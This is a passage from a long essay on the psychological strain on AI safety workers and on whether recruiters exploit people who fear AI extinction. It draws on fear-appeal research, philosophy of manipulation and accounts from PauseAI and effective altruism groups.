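This argument would be strong if its premise were true. The first commenter replied with figures on MATS and other fellowships, which largely support the reply on job security. Some AI safety fellowships pay well, but many last only three to five months, after which the fellow has to apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. Postdoc contracts tend to run for a year or more, so an AI safety researcher can earn more than a postdoc but have a less secure income.

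Both explanations are probably right about different complaints. Short contracts can't explain the fear of death that some of the survey's respondents reported. But the two most common complaints, trouble switching off and imposter syndrome, are also widespread among medieval historians, and the respondents' ages and short careers suggest that many were at the stage when academics struggle too. Guilt could come from either source. A third commenter added that believing the work is enormously important may both cause the strain and motivate people to change career, so an organisation that talked its staff out of that belief might lose them.

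The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If insecurity causes most of the distress, a researcher with a permanent post should feel much better than a fellow doing the same research on a four-month grant. If the subject causes most of it, both should feel about equally bad, and worse than people with equally insecure jobs in an ordinary area of computer science. Nobody seems to have made either comparison, though the fellowship programmes already know how to reach most of the people needed.

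For someone choosing between jobs whose main problem is uncertainty, a permanent post may be the better choice even if it is slightly less exciting. Employers and funders could also reduce this uncertainty fairly easily by lengthening grants, which would take much less time than removing the risk of extinction.

Ordinary support such as coaching and therapy exists, but people may not be finding it. One coach who has worked with this community for nearly five years reported only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences, although a directory lists 80 coaches and therapists. Staff at Rethink Wellbeing, which runs free peer-led therapy groups, say their main difficulty is reaching people. They also say participants in earlier groups gained four to eight productive hours a week. That figure deserves caution because it comes from the organisation itself.

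Someone from another safety-critical industry recalled that when similar problems came up at several companies, the people responsible met regularly to compare what they were seeing. The meetings were about technical and operational questions, but looking back, the person said they had also made a difficult problem feel less lonely. This is one person's memory, but such meetings would be easy to try.

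### A move that went badly and one that went well

An anonymous member of the effective altruism movement described a career change that failed. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the people in AI safety came from it. The member had loved their job working with children. In 2020 they joined a reading group and a fellowship. Rational arguments and people they respected convinced them that the movement needed them and that leaving their job was the right thing to do.

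They then spent years being unproductive and unhappy. Many people around them were also suffering and kept working, so they did too. When they tried to return to their old career, they could no longer do it as well, and the family support they had counted on as a fallback wasn't available. They wrote that they are "not ok with being collateral damage for the cause," and they would pay about a third of everything they own to undo the decision.

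The writer doesn't say that the new work was about AI, and they seem to have acted more from duty than from fear. Still, their case shows how a career change can go wrong in a way that volunteering seldom does. After a bad year of leafleting, they would still have had their job, their savings and their confidence in their own work. They had even planned for failure, but both of their fallbacks fell through at the same time.

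Bengio's account of his own career change is much happier. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he could no longer reconcile his work with what he believed about its dangers. He could not bear to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. He now reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and that he is more confident than ever that humanity is on a path to AI it can control.

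Bengio has gained hope and a purpose, but he apparently still feels some guilt, since he wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened to the warnings earlier. He was already among the most famous scientists in his field, though, and could found an organisation instead of applying to one. He also tells the story in a letter that invites others to make a similar move. Someone who leaves teaching for a three-month fellowship faces nearly all the risks the anonymous writer faced and has very few of Bengio's advantages.

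The anonymous writer wishes that people had encouraged them to keep their job and existing volunteering, take on one project for the movement, and see how that went before giving anything up. A person frightened by AI could do the same with an evening course or a few months of part-time research, and notice whether they sleep better or worse and whether anyone finds the work useful.

A three-month trial takes up only a twelfth of a three-year deadline, and applications to competitive programmes often take months anyway, so people who expect catastrophe within a few years can usually spare the time, even if they may feel that they can't. The trial would be a mistake mainly for someone with a firm offer that will expire, and even they can ask their employer for unpaid leave before resigning.

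## Recruiting people who are afraid

The anonymous writer who gave up a job working with children did so partly because people they respected had convinced them that a movement needed them. Those people probably meant well, but a group of sincere people can still treat frightened or unhappy recruits unfairly. Critics have accused both the pause movement and student recruiters of something like this.

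### Exploitation, manipulation and honest warning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The word "unfair" matters because taking advantage of a weakness can be fair, as when a chess player attacks a weak spot in an opponent's defence.

The philosopher John Locke described a case that does seem unfair. A merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100, knowing that the captain will have to pay. Locke objected to charging one person more because that person was desperate. He did not object to a merchant charging more for corn in a town close to famine, as long as the buyers could afford it, because that was the going rate there.

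If AI is as dangerous as campaigners believe, recruiters may reasonably ask a lot of everybody. But they exploit a frightened person if they ask for more because fear has made that person unable to refuse. One way to check is to ask whether a calm person with the same values and information would agree to the request.

The captain who pays £5,000 still saves his ship, so exploitation can leave its victim better off. The philosopher Joel Feinberg went further, holding that exploitation can occur without harm and with the victim's fully voluntary consent, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So a volunteer who feels much better after joining a campaign could still have a complaint about how it recruited them.

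Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers three main accounts, on which a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason, tricks them into a faulty belief or emotion, or puts pressure on them. Its examples include guilt trips, peer pressure, and making someone more afraid of an option so that they drop it. But graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body aren't obviously manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them. If manipulation is a kind of trickery, whether it is manipulative to frighten someone depends on whether the fear fits the danger.

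This is hard to apply to AI because experts disagree about the size of the danger. Suppose a campaigner sincerely believes that catastrophe is 90% likely, frightens a student accordingly, and is wrong. Some philosophers would say that the campaigner manipulated the student, because the fear was excessive, while others would say not, because the campaigner thought it was appropriate. The student is equally distressed either way, which is a good reason for campaigners to mention that informed people disagree about the danger.

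People can also mislead without saying anything false. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes someone who argues for a conclusion they believe but leaves out a fact because the listener might count it as evidence against that conclusion. A recruiter does this if they know that campaigning made some volunteers miserable but don't mention it, to avoid putting newcomers off.

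Exploitation and manipulation can occur separately. The anchor seller exploits the captain without manipulating him, because the price is clear. Someone who exaggerates the danger of a lump to get a friend to see a doctor manipulates the friend but gains nothing from it. An honest warning involves neither. The speaker says what they believe and how sure they are, and lets the listener decide what to do. They may also argue for a particular action, and that isn't manipulation just because the listener ends up scared.

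### How fear appeals work

A recruiter who describes extinction and then asks for help is making a fear appeal. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential model of these messages, in which people judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

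People who think a threat is serious and believe they can take effective action tend to try to reduce the danger. Those who see a serious threat but no good response tend to try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* calls these responses danger control and fear control. They closely resemble problem-focused and emotion-focused coping. A father who reads that AI could kill his children may write to his legislator if he thinks letters work. If he doesn't, he may close the page and decide it was all hype.

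In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants. They compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured how far attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved towards what the message recommended. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the last column converts these into the chance that a random person who saw the frightening message scored higher than a random person who didn't. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

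| Type of message | Effect | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 58% |
| Said that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 62% |
| Said neither | 0.21 | 56% |
| Asked for a one-time action | 0.43 | 62% |
| Asked for a repeated action | 0.21 | 56% |

Fear appeals therefore have a modest effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found the most defensive responses when a message aroused strong fear but gave people little confidence that they could do anything effective about the threat. Both results can be true, because a message can put some people on the defensive and still persuade others.

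These messages also raised fear by a full standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers measured it, more than three times the average effect on attitudes and behaviour. The meta-analysis didn't cover how long the fear lasted or how it affected people's sleep. More fear didn't seem to make the messages more effective. In 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear, the difference in effect was −0.05, with a plausible range from −0.34 to 0.24. If this holds for AI, recruiters who try to frighten people who are already afraid add to their distress for no clear gain.

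In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), messages that told people the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they were capable of the action made no clear difference. But these comparisons are mostly between different studies, and only one study varied the two kinds of reassurance independently.

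The most useful part of a fear appeal is the claim that the recommended action will work, and this is the claim AI campaigners can least support. A health service can truthfully say that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus. Nobody can say with similar confidence that a letter to a legislator prevents extinction, and even a successful campaign would barely change each volunteer's own risk. Campaigners therefore have a reason to overstate what the action will achieve when they recruit frightened people, who have a reason to believe them.

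Most of this research is about health, where the action protects the person who takes it. For messages about the environment or society, which are probably closer to AI, Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06, while Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24. Effects on behaviour are also less certain than effects on attitudes. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal made no difference.

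### PauseAI's page on hopelessness

The end of PauseAI's page on the psychology of existential risk closely fits Witte's model, perhaps unintentionally. Most of the page advises campaigners on why other people find the danger hard to discuss, believe or understand. The end addresses people who do take the danger seriously, and compares their hopelessness to a cancer diagnosis. PauseAI immediately tells them they can help. It assures them that writing a letter, protesting, donating or joining a community isn't that hard, which is a claim about self-efficacy, and that these actions have a real impact, which is a claim about response efficacy. Then it invites them to join.

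There is nothing wrong with this order, since a doctor who tells a patient that they have cancer should go on to discuss treatment. But a good doctor also says how often the treatment works and what the side effects are. On this page, PauseAI doesn't say how large the impact is, mention that campaigners can burn out or become more frightened, or suggest where a reader in despair could get help. The writer does admit to feeling stressed and anxious while writing, partly because of the pressure to act, which is the closest the page comes to mentioning a downside.

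PauseAI also advises campaigners to make the danger more personal for listeners who aren't troubled by the end of the world, by reminding them of their friends and family: "All the people you care about will die." In context this seems to mean that they will die if the catastrophe happens, since PauseAI has just argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would matter enormously. A campaigner who repeats the line could easily leave out that condition and present a risk as a certainty.

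The advice is meant for people who feel too little, and helping someone grasp what a number means is not trickery. But frightened people also read the page, including its claim that extinction risks ought to provoke something more like the adrenaline of a life-or-death emergency. Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, argues against living in that state.

The page offers hope and "very rewarding work," but it does not promise an end to anxiety. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has described the work less cheerfully. In a conversation published in 2023, he and Ivanov, a psychotherapist with several clients in AI safety, compared their reactions to the danger. Meindertsma had thought about AI risk for years without fear, until he pictured how it could go wrong in his own life. He then cried every few days for perhaps two months. He called acting on the danger one way of coping with it, alongside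 denying it or deciding that being replaced by AI would be fine.

Meindertsma found campaigning much less fun than his regular job writing code and working on databases. He felt a huge responsibility, and sometimes had to hide from the truth to function. Ivanov found AI safety a lot of fun, though he also noticed that he thought less about the danger during a couple of months when he was too ill to work on it. Newcomers would learn more about what they were joining from these two accounts than from a promise of rewarding work.

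Meindertsma also gave a more sympathetic explanation for putting an invitation straight after bad news. He thinks that people reject the idea of extinction partly because it makes them feel powerless, and that a proposal such as a pause makes the idea easier to take in. On this view, the invitation helps people face the danger as well as bringing in members.

### Whether extinction is a good recruiting message

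Warnings about extinction may not bring in many people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation.

A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

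This shows which messages people prefer, but not what they do after reading one. A theme ranked last out of six might still persuade plenty of people, and a small campaign may need only a few. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, but admit that they inferred this from research on other subjects. The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues gives this explanation little support. It did not confirm several predictions about messages that mention death, although their same-day effect was about half that of other messages (0.16 against 0.34, with slightly overlapping uncertainty ranges).

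Recruiting people through their worries about jobs would frighten them less, but could be less candid. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to safety testing and audits that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A campaign that wants to prevent both everyday harms and catastrophe can say so. But if a campaign talks only about jobs while its organisers care only about extinction, volunteers who find out later may reasonably feel tricked.

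### Testing the charge of exploitation

The charge against recruiters is that they use people's distress unfairly. According to this argument, many of the people who join are distressed, and the organisation gains from their joining, but it promises relief that nobody has demonstrated or keeps quiet about the downsides of joining.

No one has counted how many recruits are distressed, but the share could be high even if recruiters never look for such people. Suppose 10,000 people see an appeal and 500 of them are already distressed about AI. If 10% of the distressed people and 1% of the others join, the appeal brings in 50 distressed recruits and 95 others. Distressed people are then about a third of the recruits, despite being 5% of the audience. A group that talks mainly about extinction should expect a similar pattern, so Nirit Weiss-Blatt's worry about anxious young people looking for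 a purpose doesn't depend on anyone targeting them.

Organisations gain from recruits. PauseAI gets volunteers and donations, and a training programme with many applicants can choose better ones. In an older letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued that some people have "a significant financial incentive to spread fear", such as speaking fees or donations to nonprofits. He found the extinction scenarios vague and said they had put some school students off working on AI.

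Ng has his own interests, since those students were taking courses from a company in his investment fund's portfolio. An incentive to spread fear also doesn't make the fear mistaken, and Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic when he left to warn people. Recruiters don't exploit volunteers merely by gaining from their help. A volunteer who wants AI development to slow down benefits whenever the campaign does, so the volunteer also wants much of what the recruiter gains. This is less true of the recruiter's personal gains, such as a salary or a reputation for bringing people in.

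The complaint about false promises applies to some recruiters much more than others. "Action is the antidote to anxiety" is a promise of relief that the evidence doesn't support, but field-building organisations mostly don't make that promise. Recruiters more often leave out the costs, which is manipulation in Breakey's sense only if they know about the costs and omit them on purpose. A new volunteer who has never heard of activist burnout isn't manipulating anybody, but a national organiser who has watched people burn out can't claim ignorance.

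Even if all of this were true of a group, whether it had used people's distress unfairly would also depend on what it asked them to do. A recruiter who overpromises relief to get someone to staff a stall for two hours has done something wrong, but the volunteer loses very little. The charge is most serious when a group relies on a person's fear to get them to agree to a large request.

### Criticism of student recruitment

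The most detailed complaints about recruitment concern effective altruism groups at universities. They are several years old and describe a period when the movement was putting a lot of money and energy into student groups. They are more about social pressure than fear.

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critic who had kept away from such a group objects to organisers who read out prepared scripts and record details of conversations in a database without asking. One organiser admitted that they would "kind of want to" play any series of moves that would turn a new student into an AI safety researcher. The critic thinks these methods select for the wrong people, and invents two students to show how. Alice questions the assumptions in her first session, gets no proper answer and leaves. Bob came to university feeling aimless and would secretly like somebody to tell him what to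 do. He finds the arguments persuasive and stays, though he wouldn't know how to tell if they were wrong.

The critic mostly worries about losing Alice, but Bob is the one a group could exploit. He wants a purpose and friends so badly that he has little reason to look for flaws in the argument. If he were also terrified of extinction, he would find it even harder to say no.

A former president of one American group described being in roughly Bob's position. Three months after getting involved, they went to a conference and then a retreat, where almost everyone told them that AI safety mattered most. They had no time to read opposing arguments, went home convinced, and needed several months to "sober up."

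As president, they then treated other students similarly. At the end of an introductory course, two of five students named AI safety as the most pressing problem, though neither had a background in AI. The president encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced programmes, and didn't follow up with the other three. The writer suspects, however, that they overestimate how much organisers persuade people, because those who stay often already held similar views.

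Another member of the movement worried that young people can find it hard to leave. A student may graduate with all their friends in effective altruism, move into a shared house with people from its organisations and feel that only a job at one of those organisations would count. The movement has then "sort of totalised their social environment and mental space." The member didn't know how often this happens and pointed out that many other students join, make friends and go on to ordinary careers.

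Some practices have changed, or were better to begin with. A community organiser in Germany replied that their team runs its university work mainly as professional networking and mentoring, and encourages people to keep friends, jobs and sources of information outside the movement. A former worker on intensive rationality workshops recalled that the staff, many of whom feared extinction, never used that atmosphere to argue for work on AI. Others suggested giving AI safety its own groups, and some universities, including Harvard, now have them. Students who join one at least know what it is about, though it can still hold retreats that leave them no time to think.

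### What recruiters can say in reply

Recruiters can reply that people have a right to a true warning. Someone who believes that AI may kill everybody within ten years would wrong their neighbours by keeping quiet to spare their feelings, since the neighbours might want to vote or spend their time differently. This is a good defence of warning people, but it doesn't justify every request that follows the warning, because a campaigner can describe the danger without asking the listener for anything.

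They can also point out that volunteers consent. Frightened adults can still make decisions, and turning them away for their own good would be insulting and might exclude them from the only group that takes their fear seriously. But medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. A person who agrees to organise a local group without hearing that previous organisers burned out also hasn't really agreed to that risk. If Feinberg is right, even full consent doesn't guarantee that the arrangement is fair.

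PauseAI US can also say in its defense that its longtime volunteer tells newcomers in crisis to put recovery ahead of activism. The charge is much weaker for people who hear this advice, but the advice doesn't help someone who reads about hopelessness on PauseAI's website and signs up without speaking to anyone.

### An afternoon, a degree and an online course

Suppose a student has slept badly for a month because she is worried about AI, and a campaigner invites her to hand out leaflets on Saturday. This would take about three hours, and she needn't go again if she hates it. A calm student who cared about AI would often agree to the same request. The campaigner gains a helper, and may be desperate for one, but he isn't taking unfair advantage of her. He would be if he said that the leaflets would cure her insomnia, or if she told him she was thinking of suicide and he kept talking about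 Saturday. If she tells him that, he should drop the leaflets and help her get urgent care.

Suppose the same campaigner urges her to leave university because there may be only three years left. If he is wrong, she could lose a degree, while he loses nothing. Her fear also makes her a poor judge of his forecast, since the thought of it already keeps her awake. If he wouldn't press a calm student with the same abilities to leave, he is asking for more because she is frightened, as the merchant did with the anchor.

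Leaving university isn't always a sign of exploitation. Jurković, the Harvard graduate, argued for leaving based on the length of a career, and the argument didn't depend on fear. An adviser can fairly tell the student about a particular job if he also tells her that forecasts vary widely, asks whether she could take a leave of absence, and encourages her to talk to someone who gains nothing from her decision. He should also be willing to wait a few weeks for an answer, or at least make sure the deadline is real if the offer can't wait.

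A course that advertises to thousands of people raises a different problem, because its organisers may never meet the people they are recruiting. If 2,000 people each spend 40 hours on a free course and 20 of them eventually get jobs in the field, the other 1,980 will have spent 79,200 hours on it, or about 44 years of full-time work. That time isn't necessarily wasted, since people can enjoy the course and learn from it. But those who enrolled because they were frightened and wanted to help may feel that they have failed, even though they were always unlikely to get a job in the field.

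The organisers gain from every extra student, because a larger pool probably contains better candidates, while the students bear most of the burden. One member of effective altruism made the same complaint about hiring, saying that organisations tell people to apply even for very competitive jobs and let the employer judge, which suits the employer but ignores the time unsuccessful applicants spend. This can happen without any single organisation mistreating anybody. Philosophers call exploitation structural when the rules of a whole system unfairly benefit one group at another's expense, and AI safety could drift towards this if organisations keep advertising for people they have no room for. Organisers could do a lot to prevent it by publishing how many people took the last course and how many of them found work.

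### What fair recruitment would require

A fair recruiter would ask no more of a frightened person than of a calm one. Recruiters can easily check this if they decide what to ask for before learning how the person feels. If someone is obviously distressed, the recruiter should usually ask for less at first and should never treat the distress as a sign of commitment.

The recruiter should describe the danger as they see it, including how unsure they are, and mention that other informed people disagree. They don't need to make a frightened person more afraid.

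Campaigners should be equally honest about the action. They might say, "This may help a little, but nobody can measure how much. Some people feel better for doing it and some get more worried." That would probably recruit fewer people than "Action is the antidote to anxiety", but it might keep a larger share of them. If 100 people join after hearing the slogan and 60 leave within a year, 40 remain. The honest version would do as well if it attracted only 80 people and half of them stayed. Nobody seems to have compared the two. A campaign could do so by alternating the wording on its sign-up page and counting who is still active after a year.

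Larger requests need more care, particularly if they are hard to undo. Someone asked to help at a stall needs little more than a clear description of the job. Before someone agrees to run a local group, they should hear from a person who used to run one, if possible one who quit. Before someone leaves a job or a degree, they need time, a realistic estimate of their chances, and advice from outside the organisation.

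Members also have to be able to leave without losing all their friends. Groups can encourage them to keep other friendships and interests, and can still invite former volunteers to social events. They should ask people why they left, because organisers who count only new members will tend to look for more people like Bob. Every group that recruits by talking about extinction should also tell newcomers where to get professional help, and not offer activism as a substitute.

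Some campaigners will think these scruples are a luxury, because one student's lost degree would matter little if a less scrupulous approach brought in enough people to save 8 billion lives. That reasoning is sound if you judge actions only by their consequences, and unfair methods can work. But recruiters almost never know whether their methods will have that effect. They do know that they are asking a frightened student to give up her degree, while the benefit depends on a disputed forecast, on her being good at the work, and on the work making a difference. If she later finds out that they played on her fear, she may also warn others away from the campaign. A recruiter who believes that giving up her degree would be worth it can tell her everything and see whether she agrees.
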